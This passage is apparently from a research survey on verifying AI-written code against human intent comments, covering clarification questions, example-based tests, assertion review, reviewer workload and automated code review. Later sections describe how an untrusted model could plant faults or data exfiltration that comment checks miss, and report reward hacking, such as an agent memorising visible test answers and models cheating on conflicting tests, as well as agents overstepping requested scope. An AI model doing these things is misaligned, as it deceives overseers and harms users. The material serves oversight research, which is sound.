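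A previous verdict had more influence on some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 28 points lower when the prompt said the code had already been marked safe than when it said the code had been marked vulnerable. Gemini's was 4 points lower, and GPT 5.2's was 9 points higher. False alarms moved by about as much as correct finds, so the cues changed how often the models reported flaws without making them more accurate. A model-written comment such as "this function has passed review" might have a similar effect, though Shahriar and colleagues did not put their cues inside the code.

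### Protecting the person's comment

The most direct protection is to keep the original comment where the agent can't edit it, such as in a read-only file, and use that copy for every check. An ordinary program can then report any difference between the original and the comment in the source code. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) applies the same principle to bug reports. A model infers from the patch alone what problem the patch appears to solve, then compares that with the original report. It repeats this comparison with the original after each revision.

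Telling the agent what it may change also helps. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs, but never when the prompt ended with a list of what was allowed and out of scope. However, zero cases in 76 is compatible with a true rate of about 4%, and unlike a read-only file, the list depends on the agent's cooperation.

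Sometimes the person's comment does need to change. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* recommends showing revisions to acceptance criteria (the conditions the finished software must meet) as differences from the old text. The agent could propose changes to an intent comment the same way, and the person could see at once that it had removed the sentence about ValueError.

It also helps to record who wrote each comment. Version control lists whoever saved the change, so a comment by an agent can appear under a person's name. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a system that separates what a person wrote from what a model wrote. The person writes the intent, with examples, and a model drafts the detailed specification from it. A log records what the person accepted, and the system blocks any commit in which the code no longer matches the specification.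 People often read only part of a specification, so one that a person accepted should count for less than one that a person wrote. There seems to be no study of whether recording authorship reduces errors.

If a record shows who wrote each comment, a program can delete the model's comments and keep the person's before a judge reads the code. This removes claims like "correct code", but it can also remove useful evidence. In *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, Rahman and Sakib (2026) planted security flaws in a program that moves assets between blockchains. Five open models correctly diagnosed the flaws in 24% of attempts without comments and in 60% with the original comments, some of which described the flaw. In the sensor function, a model's comment that "n is assumed to be positive" would be a strong hint that the check for small n is missing.

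A sensible compromise is to run the judge twice, with and without the model's comments, and look more closely when the verdicts differ. But deleting comments doesn't remove every superficial influence. When Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names in Python programs with random letters, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 36.9% to 44.6%. Tests avoid both problems because comments and variable names don't affect what the code returns, but the tests must be based on the person's wording, not the agent's rewrite.

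## What the comment leaves out and whether people can supply it

Protecting the person's comment from edits preserves what they wrote, but they may want more than that. Comparing the comment with the code can't reveal this intent gap, so a tool has to get the missing information from the person, who may not realise that anything is missing.

### Four kinds of gap

A phrase in a comment can have more than one meaning, as "the last n readings" does. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. It sorts the gaps in programming tasks into ten types. Undefined terms and unclear output formats are the most common in its data. Other types include how to break ties, whether a range includes its endpoints, and what unit a number is in.

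A comment can also leave out edge cases, which are unusual inputs that need a decision. The sensor comment doesn't cover the case where none of the last n readings is valid, or the case where the list has fewer than n readings. If n is 10 and the list has four readings, Python takes all four and the function returns their average, but the person might prefer an error.

People rarely mention constraints that seem obvious to them, such as limits on side effects. Suppose a version of the sensor function deletes the invalid readings from the caller's list before it computes the average. It could still return exactly what the comment describes, but the person would lose data. A judge that reports under-promises could catch this because the deletion is visible in the code. Speed and security problems are harder to catch, since a slow or unsafe function may contain no line that looks like an extra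 behaviour.

Coding agents often have to guess such limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines underspecified instructions by testing five set-ups of widely used agents on 69 families of system administration tasks. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction left the target unclear. Hints about how much damage a mistake could do had little effect on their behaviour.

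Finally, some requirements span several functions. The sensor function assumes that the newest reading is at the end of the list. Another function might add each new reading at the front, under the comment "Store a reading". Both functions match their comments, yet the program averages the oldest readings. Both comments omit the requirement that readings run from oldest to newest.

Programmers can state such a requirement formally as a class invariant, a property that a data structure must keep through every operation on it. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of contracts for single functions, and cites a tool that generates invariants for data structures in C++. Programmers could also write the requirement in a comment on the whole module, but a check that receives only one function and that function's comment would not apply it.

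### Requirements removed on purpose

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, built a small benchmark from 49 Python exercises to measure how often code matches its description but still violates what the person wanted. They removed requirements from each description and turned them into hidden tests. A separate "stated" test covered only what the shortened description still required. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five programs per exercise.

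For each exercise, the intent violation rate is

programs that pass the stated test but fail a hidden one / programs that pass the stated test.

The overall violation rate is the average over all exercises with at least one program that passed the stated test. Sonnet passed 94.3% of the stated tests and had a violation rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1 passed 92.7% and had a violation rate of 63.5%. With so few exercises, the 95% confidence intervals for the violation rates are wide (40–68% and 50–77%), so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

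The violations were nearly all-or-nothing. Of the 47 exercises that counted for Sonnet, all of its passing programs violated the intent in 25 and none did in 20. The other two had rates of 0.4 and 0.2, which gives

(25 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 47 = 54.5%.

Whether a model meets an unstated requirement depends largely on whether its usual solution happens to do so. One task was described as finding the prime factors of a number, and the hidden requirement was to list them in ascending order. Every program did this, because the standard method finds the factors in that order. Another task was described as finding the unique elements of a list, with the same hidden requirement, and every program that passed the stated test failed the hidden one.

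Some of the hidden requirements were impossible to guess, even for an expert programmer. One exercise asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case, and the removed rule was to reverse the text if it contains no letters. Another asked for a sorted list, and the removed rule was to sort in descending order if the sum of the first and last numbers is even. The 54.5% and 63.5% are poor estimates of how often models ignore things that people reasonably take for granted, because they depend on which rules the researchers removed and on one person's judgement of what counted as the intent.

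The pilot shows that passing the stated tests can be almost no evidence that a program meets the unstated requirements. Even a comment checker that works correctly would approve most of these programs, since they do what the shortened description asks. The all-or-nothing pattern is also a problem for the method of generating several programs and looking for differences between them, since programs that all omit the same rule may well agree.

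### Asking before writing the code

A model could ask the person about the gaps before writing anything, but models tend to ask too little. To build ClarifyCodeBench, two PhD students removed one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems and wrote a question that would recover each piece. The models could ask one question at a time and received the missing information if their question matched one of the students'.

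The problems required 1.65 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 with extended reasoning. The best model found the gap 30% of the time when a problem had one, and found both only 8% of the time when it had two. The models usually missed gaps about how to compare items or in what order to apply changes.

Newer models still miss most of the gaps if left to decide for themselves. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 asked about only 15% of them, although 59% of its questions were on target. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, raised the share of gaps it asked about to 37%, while 50% of the questions were on target. Their method has four steps:

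1. The model lists many possible questions, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It removes questions that don't concern the program's behaviour or that the description already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs under each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
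4. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to five, and skips any that earlier answers have settled.

For the sensor function, one question could be whether "the last n readings" includes invalid ones. Programs written to match each answer return different outputs for the example readings, 40 and 30, so CONTRA would keep the question. It would discard a question about speed, because a fast program and a slow one return the same output.

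An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the same description and asks questions if their outputs differ. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ClarifyGPT raised GPT-4's score on a set of Python exercises from 71% to 81%. But outputs can also differ because one program has a bug. With GPT-5-mini on ClarifyCodeBench, ClarifyGPT covered 37% of the gaps, but only 14% of its questions were on target. CONTRA covered 35% of the gaps, and 36% of its questions were on target. These figures may understate how useful the questions are, because a sensible question about anything the students had not removed counts as a miss.

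Training can also make models more likely to ask for clarification. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) did so for 85.6% of vague instructions, though these were for general tasks rather than programming.

The answers can make a large difference to the finished software. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, created 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then builds the software without further help. These are the shares of tasks in which the software passed every test:

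| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the first and last columns for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

Part of the gain probably has little to do with the intent gap as most people understand it. The tests depend on how the software is started and what format it uses, and an agent that never asks has to guess. The agents had specific instructions to ask about these details.

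The simulated client was also unusually helpful. It was a language model that had the complete requirements, and a second copy of the model checked every reply before the agent received it. Real clients may not know the answer yet. In the original conversations on Upwork, an average of 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. Agents can also misunderstand a clear answer. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents afterwards, they answered incorrectly on 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

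### Accepting or rejecting examples

Some people find a concrete example easier to discuss than a general question. TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested with programmers, uses examples to find out what the person wants:

1. A model writes several programs and several tests from the person's description.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
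3. It shows the person the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The person accepts the test, rejects it, or answers that the behaviour is undefined for that input.
5. TiCoder removes every program that conflicts with the answer, and can then show another test.
6. It returns the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the tests that the person accepted.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many programs pass it and how many fail it, and computes

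score = smaller count / larger count.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the sensor comment. Given the example readings, six return 40 and four return 30. A test that expects 40 scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the person rejects the test, TiCoder removes the six programs that return 40.

But if all ten programs return 40, the score is 0 and the test goes to the bottom of the list, so the person may never see the example that would have revealed the misunderstanding. TiCoder therefore works best when the model's programs return different results, and the *DevIntent* results suggest that they often don't. CONTRA partly avoids this problem by deliberately writing programs for different answers to a question, but the model still has to generate that question.

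In the user study, fifteen programmers, six from industry and nine from universities, worked on three short Python tasks. Each task had five programs, four of them faulty, and participants had to identify the correct one or say that there was none. Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One assistant showed all five programs. Another first showed two tests to accept or reject, and the third showed the inputs from those tests but asked the participant to supply the outputs.

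Participants gave the right answer 40% of the time without tests, 84% when they accepted or rejected tests, and 64% when they supplied the outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Reviewing tests did not significantly change the total time, but participants reported less mental effort when they did so. Tests also helped them understand the task. One participant without tests struggled to work out what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they made up an example.

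The study's conditions favoured TiCoder. Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that each caught one or two of the faulty programs, and the participants worked from a written description of someone else's intent. With real requests, the first test proposed is often wrong. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), it matched the intended behaviour for 61% of problems in one set of exercises and 73% in another.

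The difference between accepting an output and supplying one was clearest in an edge case of one task, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 accepted it, but when the assistant hid the answer, half of the participants wrote 3. When someone answers 3, TiCoder removes every correct program, because they all return 0. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip a test when they are unsure.

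The study doesn't show whether participants would have rejected the test if it had wrongly expected 3. They rejected the wrong tests in another task, but those mistakes were easier to notice. For example, one test accepted a capital letter in text that was supposed to be all lowercase.

### Reading the code in English

A few examples can't show everything a program does. Yuan and colleagues propose verifiable literate programming, which translates the whole program into structured English for the person to review. In their study of bugs in model-written code, 82–83% of the bugs could be recognised from the translation. Most of the rest involved technical details of Python and its libraries.

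The translation uses mostly fixed rules, so it should stay close to what the code does. Unlike an ordinary summary, it keeps every condition, loop and calculation. A language model writes only the parts that would be hard to read if translated literally, such as calls to library functions. For the sensor function, the translation might read roughly as follows:

```text
Take the last n items of readings as recent.
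For each item in recent, keep it if it is valid.
Return the sum of the kept items divided by how many there are.
```

Someone who wanted the last three valid readings could notice from the first two lines that the code does the steps in the wrong order. Like the back-translation of a contract, the description has one meaning where the comment had two. It is less helpful for the empty case, because it shows the division but the person still has to realise that the number of kept items could be zero.

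A mismatch detector saves the person from having to read every line. It splits the prompt and the translation into small units and links the ones that correspond. If part of the prompt has no link, the code may lack a step, and if part of the translation has no link, the code may do something extra. A language model examines the unlinked parts and compares the linked units. It then highlights suspicious lines and asks the person about them.

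In the sensor example, nothing in the translation matches the sentence about ValueError, so the detector should prompt the person to say whether the code needs to raise the error. It might also prompt them to say which readings "the last n" refers to. The person can accept the suggested change, keep the line as it is, or explain what they want. A model then repairs the code, and the cycle repeats.

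After the person approves the translation, the tool checks details that people are poor at checking. A language model reviews the use of library functions, and a program called CrossHair searches for inputs that break any assertions the person approved. CrossHair uses bounded model checking, which covers many inputs at once but only up to a set limit, so it is stronger than a few tests but weaker than a full proof.

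Yuan and colleagues tested the method on general Python tasks and on programs that implement trading strategies from finance papers. The share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The users in these tests were simulated by a language model that had access to the correct program but could only answer what the tool asked.

Eight real people also tried the method, four with professional programming experience and four with little experience. They worked on eight tasks using four methods, including ClarifyGPT and TiCoder, so each method had only 16 sessions. Their success rate with literate programming was between the simulated users' rates for the two models. Participants rated it highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident in the code, but it slowed them down on short tasks.

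With GPT-5.4, the tool asked about 9 questions per general task and 86 per finance task. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so most were worth asking, but few people would want to answer 86 for one task.

Some gaps remained even then. One task was to write a program that deletes certain files and records their names in a log. The benchmark's tests also required a particular logging function, which the prompt never mentioned. Nothing in the prompt or the code would have led the detector to generate a question about it.

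### How well people judge assertions

All these remedies assume that people can recognise a correct statement of what they want. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for formal postconditions in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They recruited 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with a docstring and a postcondition written by a language model, and judged whether the postcondition correctly described the function. Half of the postconditions in the collection were incorrect.

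Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers did no better. People who spotted an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

A person's approval is weak evidence that a postcondition is correct. Participants accepted 74% of correct postconditions and 51% of incorrect ones, so by Bayes' rule an approval multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.74/0.51, or about 1.45. If 75% of postconditions are correct to begin with, about 81% of the approved ones are correct.

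The largest difference was for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements shared by two lists. Of the participants who saw its correct postcondition, 92% judged it accurately, compared with 10% of those who saw this incorrect one:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result, and `l1` and `l2` are the two lists. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns a single 1. But the postcondition keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, so it requires `[1, 1]` and rejects the correct result.

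In this study, an incorrect postcondition is one that rejects some correct output. People often find that mistake later because the assertion fails on good code. A postcondition that is too weak causes no such failure. Participants also rated how completely each postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of faulty programs that each one catches. The correlation was 0.18, so participants had only a slight sense of which postconditions were stronger.

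Participants who saw an English comment that described the postcondition exactly were not significantly more accurate than those who saw no comment. Accuracy was 54% with vague comments, which left out part of what the postcondition required, and 63% with no comment, although that difference may be due to chance. The drop in accuracy from exact to vague comments was statistically significant. Vague comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25.

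Favourable ratings can hide such errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated the tool's specifications about as high in quality as the reference versions, but the study didn't measure whether they could detect a wrong specification.

### Which form people judge best

These are the results in which people's answers can be scored as right or wrong:

| What people saw | Study | What they had to do | Correct |
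|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs | Fakhoury and colleagues | Find the correct program | 40% |
| Five programs, after supplying outputs for two inputs | Fakhoury and colleagues | Find the correct program | 64% |
| Five programs, after accepting or rejecting two tests | Fakhoury and colleagues | Find the correct program | 84% |
| A correct postcondition | Kaufman and colleagues | Judge whether it is correct | 74% |
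| An incorrect postcondition | Kaufman and colleagues | Judge whether it is correct | 49% |

The two studies gave people different things to judge, which may explain why one found that people make good use of model-written checks and the other found that people judge them badly. To judge a test, a person only has to work out the right answer for one input. A postcondition has to hold for every input, so to reject it the person usually has to find an input where it fails. When Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud, the programmers used such a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition to be incorrect. Most often, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it.

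The outcomes differ as well. The 84% measures whether people found the right program with help from a tool that had removed some of the wrong ones, not how well they judged the tests. People may be too willing to accept a wrong test, especially for an edge case, and a study with 15 participants could easily have missed this.

It is harder to tell whether plain English helps, because Yuan and colleagues report success rates and satisfaction but not how often people judged a line of the translation correctly. Their results don't contradict the assertion study's finding that explanations failed to help, since people in that study still had to judge a formal statement as well as read the English. Yuan and colleagues' method replaces the code with English, and their tool directs attention to particular lines. Users of literate programming reported higher confidence, but this is not strong evidence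 in its favour, because confidence had little to do with accuracy in the assertion study.

Concrete inputs with their outputs therefore have the best support so far, though no study has tested all three forms on the same mistakes. A tool could also use them to explain the other forms. For the sensor function, it could find an input on which two plausible postconditions differ and ask about the output, rather than ask whether a postcondition is correct. It might ask, "For the readings 10, 99, 30 and 50, where 99 is invalid, the average of the last 3 is 40. Is that right?" Answering requires no knowledge of Python, and someone who wanted 30 would probably notice.

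Examples work well for ambiguous wording and edge cases, where one input can show the difference. They work less well for speed, security and requirements that span several functions, because a wrong program can return the right output for every example. A person could state these constraints once for a whole project, for instance that no function may change its caller's data. A tool could then add them to each comment before checking the code, though this only helps with constraints that somebody remembers to write down.

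## What the checks add to oversight at scale

Someone who supervises code through its comments reads all the comments but only the functions that a check flags. They can cover more code this way than by reading everything only if the check flags few enough functions and each flag is quick enough to settle.

### Flags and reviewer hours

In Farrag's replication, language model judges asked only for a verdict rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of faulty ones. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to settle each function that DocPrism flagged. For 10,000 programs, these figures give:

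| Base rate | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision | Faulty programs missed | Time to settle the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 333 | 75% | 10 | 110–331 hours |
| 1% | 99 | 366 | 21% | 1 | 39–116 hours |

Reading all 10,000 programs at the same pace would take 833–2,500 hours. If 1% of them are faulty, the check flags 465 programs, 99 of which are faulty. A random sample of 465 programs would include about 5 faulty ones.

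The person also has to write the comments. At a minute each, 10,000 comments take 167 hours, whether or not anyone reads the code afterwards. Even with that time included, the check could let the person supervise roughly four to five times as much code when the base rate is 10%, and five to nine times as much when it is 1%.

These estimates are optimistic. The 3.7% rate applies to short, self-contained functions with complete written requirements, after Farrag had removed the programs that turned out to be defective. Before their removal, the rate was 10.6%, which at a 1% base rate would mean about 1,050 false flags and 9% precision. A bare verdict also lacks the explanation and highlighted passages that helped Xu and colleagues settle each flag. Requiring the judge to explain its verdict and propose a fix raises the number of flags at a 1% base rate from 465 to 683, or 57–171 hours of work.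 DocPrism flagged 17% of real open-source functions, which would mean 1,700 flags per 10,000 functions and 142–425 hours of work.

The table also assumes that the person settles every flag correctly. Xu and colleagues took longest when they had to read other functions that the flagged one called. In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes rejecting comments on her code from OpenAI's code reviewer and discovering only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

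A written account of the same system, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), gives a formula for whether a finding is worth showing to a developer. Its expected value is

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where C_saved is the cost that a correct finding avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is any further damage from a wrong one. Suppose that checking a flag takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does no further damage. At 75% precision, flags are worth showing if the average real fault would cost more than 13 minutes later on. At 21% precision, the threshold is 47 minutes. A wrong average in a safety report easily exceeds that, but a badly worded error message may not.

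### Combining checks

Several checks together can catch more than one alone, provided they fail on different programs. Suppose two checks each accept a share m of faulty programs. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same faulty program is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m).

If two checks each miss 1% of faulty programs (m = 1%) and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both checks miss 0.01% of faulty programs, or one in 10,000. If their errors are correlated with ρ = 0.5, both miss about 0.5%, so the second check catches only half of the faulty programs that the first one misses.

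Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when from different companies.

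A code judge answers yes or no, so judges that err on the same program give the same wrong answer. Evidence from other kinds of judging suggests that judges often err on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of judge, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that higher accuracy does not necessarily make judges' errors more independent, and proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to err together. This overlap is hard to estimate without known answers, because the usual statistical methods assume independent errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that these methods therefore fail when models share errors.

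In practice, the same system often writes the code and judges it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 review conversations in which an AI agent commented on code by an AI agent, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code. (This is a different Zhong from the *CCISOLVER* paper.) *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of software researchers, recommends using different models to write code and to write the tests that probe it. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that this helps, but less than the number of models would imply.

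Adding a different kind of check should help more than adding another judge, because running a test or checking a proof doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code. But a model still has to write the test or contract from the comment, so if the models share a misreading of "the last n readings", the wrong function can pass the judge, the test and the proof.

Since some checks cost far more than others, it makes sense to run the cheap ones first:

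1. An ordinary program confirms that the person's comment is unchanged and that the code compiles and passes any existing tests.
2. Rule checks cover explicit conditions, such as the one for ValueError.
3. A language model judge gives a bare verdict on every function, and explains and proposes a fix only for those it rejects.
4. A model writes tests from the comment for rejected functions and for risky ones.
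5. A contract and a proof cover the few functions where a fault would be very costly.
6. The person receives the remaining flags with the evidence for each.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence. Guo and colleagues tested a similar one on patches from coding agents. Their system first rejected any attempt that changed no code, then any patch that caused a new static error. Next, a model wrote a test, which the system kept only if it failed on the old code for the right reason. Any patches still undecided after these steps went to Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model.

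On 121 attempts by GPT-5.4, the sequence of checks caught 76% of the defective patches but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. If one patch in ten were defective, only 11% of its rejections would be correct, barely above the 10% base rate. The automatic stages settled 36 of the 121 cases. The small reviewer made 19 of the 21 false rejections, so the result is stronger evidence against that reviewer than against the order of the checks.

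The generated tests were also weak. When a patch failed one, the patch was defective 82% of the time. When a patch passed, it was acceptable only 30% of the time, about the same as the share among all patches that changed any code, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable. Tests performed worse when the model that wrote them couldn't see the patch, even though hiding it should have made the tests more independent. Guo and colleagues' requirement that a test fail on the old code also can't filter tests for a new function, since every test fails before the function exists.

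Other studies cover individual steps. Farrag ran Jin and Chen's filter, which compares a rejected program with the judge's proposed fix. On the audited Python programs, it lowered false rejection from 12.5% to 8.6% but raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter worked as well with examples printed in the requirement as with the benchmarks' hidden tests, so an intent comment with one or two examples might be enough to use it. Asking for an explanation only after a rejection, as in step 3, is untested. It would need a second call to the model, and the verdict might change, because 28 of the 167 rejections of correct programs that Farrag sampled twice became acceptances.

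### Behaviour that nobody requested

The error rates above cover unintentional mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues also consider that an AI system could intentionally introduce severe faults into the code it writes, and argue that developers can't assume these systems are trustworthy.

Comments are a poor defence against an untrusted author because they rarely specify what a function must not do. Suppose a version of the sensor function returns the right average and raises the ValueError, but also sends the readings to an outside server. It still obeys the rule, passes the tests and satisfies the postcondition, because all of these concern its result. Sending the readings is an under-promise, and DocPrism deletes under-promises before anyone sees them.

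DocPrism is usable because it deletes reports of code behavior that the comment doesn't mention, but only those reports could reveal a deliberate addition. For code from an untrusted author, a high score on over-promises and direct mismatches is therefore no reassurance about deliberate additions.

A tool could instead sort under-promises by their effects. It could discard details that stay inside the function, such as moving to the start of a list. It could then report undocumented behaviour that reaches outside the function by changing the caller's data, writing a file, starting another program or using the network. Static analysis can find many of these effects without a language model. Nobody seems to have measured how many reports would remain, so it's unclear whether people would keep reading them.

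Permissions are a stronger protection because they don't depend on anyone noticing the behaviour. If a program has no network access unless a person grants it, the sensor function can't send the readings anywhere, even if its comment leaves that behaviour out. Dafny applies a similar rule to memory by letting a method change existing objects only if its contract lists them. A person can set such limits once for a whole project, but the limits can't stop a program from misusing access it needs for its real job.

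The figures for reviewer hours also don't apply to an untrusted author. Farrag's 1.0% is an average over faults that nobody had selected for being hard to detect. An author that wants a fault to survive would favor faults that the check is likely to miss, so the relevant number is the acceptance rate for the kind of fault the check handles worst. That rate can be very high even when the average is low.

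OpenAI uses the same underlying model to generate and review code, and Trębacz warns that the model may write faults that its own reviews overlook. Trębacz and colleagues say they can't measure this risk cleanly, so they instead compare how often the reviewer finds problems that developers act on. They report that it is similarly effective on model-written and human-written code. However, this comparison can't reveal faults that the model both writes and overlooks, because a missed fault produces no comment. In a separate test on known issues, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in model-written code, especially when it had little time to reason.

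### Training a model against the check

Developers can also use a check as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, the check scores them, and training makes the kinds of program that score well more likely. Suppose an accepted program earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. With a false rejection rate f and a false acceptance rate a, a correct program earns 1 − f on average and a faulty one earns a. The difference is

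1 − f − a.

Correct programs earn more on average than incorrect ones as long as the check's two error rates add up to less than 1. In Farrag's study, subtracting both rates from 1 gives 1 − 0.037 − 0.010 = 0.953, close to the value of 1 for a perfect check.

Random errors in a check do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models trained with a check that made errors at set rates reached peak unit-test scores of 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. At 50%, the difference above is zero and the verdict contains no information about correctness. The check with 30% errors therefore kept about four fifths of the advantage that the 5% check had over an uninformative one. Small differences between these scores mean little because they are peaks from runs that all used the same random seed.

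A judge's errors are not random in this way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that supervision by AI can introduce systematic bias as well as noise. In Mahmud's hardware tests, for example, five answers from the same model nearly always agreed, including when they were wrong. If a judge accepts one kind of faulty program every time, that kind earns the full reward, even if the judge rarely errs elsewhere. Nothing in the reward discourages it, and training may make it more common if it is easier to write than a correct program. This can happen without the model intending to deceive.

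Coding agents already satisfy visible tests without completing the stated task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 written specifications, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. (This is a different Zhao from the *Bias in the Loop* study.) The agents could run visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features and required nothing that the specification hadn't already stated. The researchers measured

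gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all agents came close to passing every visible test, but Claude Code's average gap was 43–48 percentage points, depending on how the system searched for improvements. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

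Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably honest failure, because making features work together is harder than writing each one. Either explanation is a problem for comment checks, because comparing each function with its own comment resembles running the visible tests. Every function could pass while the program as a whole does not do what the person asked.

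Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that stronger models generally cheated more. Its tests conflict with the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. Both results can hold because greater skill helps a model meet a specification when that is possible and find a way to pass when it isn't. The models in *ImpossibleBench* are more than a year old, so its cheating rates may not apply to current ones.

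These experiments put pressure on agents during a task rather than through training, but keeping some checks hidden is a precaution that applies to both. Trębacz and colleagues also recommend separate checks for training and for human use. A check used in training can be oversensitive, because its false alarms don't take up anyone's attention, and it can use extra information about the task. They warn that a model trained too hard against one reviewer may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that make later reviews less useful.

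Reusing the training check for oversight would also make a pass weaker evidence that a program is correct. A pass from Farrag's judges now multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.963/0.010, or about 96. If training taught a model to write faulty programs that the judge accepts 20% of the time, the factor would fall to about 5. The judge's score on old test cases would not change, so the people relying on the judge might not notice.

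### Automated review in use

AI companies already use language models to review code at scale. These reviewers look for faults in general rather than mismatches with a comment, but their record shows how developers respond to flags. OpenAI's early work included CriticGPT, a 2024 model that wrote critiques of code. Trębacz and colleagues say it shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment. OpenAI's current reviewer can search the whole project and run code, which increased the number of serious faults it found and reduced false alarms. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It comments on 36% of those written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent.

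OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because developers stop using a noisy tool. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more expensive approach, in which several agents search for bugs in parallel and then try to verify them. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. A person, not the system, still decides whether to approve changes.

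Studies of open-source projects give a less favourable picture. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, and *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' responses to CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer:

| Source | What developers did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Changed code after a comment, all pull requests | 52.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Changed code after a comment, Codex-written pull requests | 46% |
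| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | Accepted a CodeRabbit review | 36.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Adopted an AI agent's code suggestion | 16.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Adopted a human reviewer's code suggestion | 56.5% |

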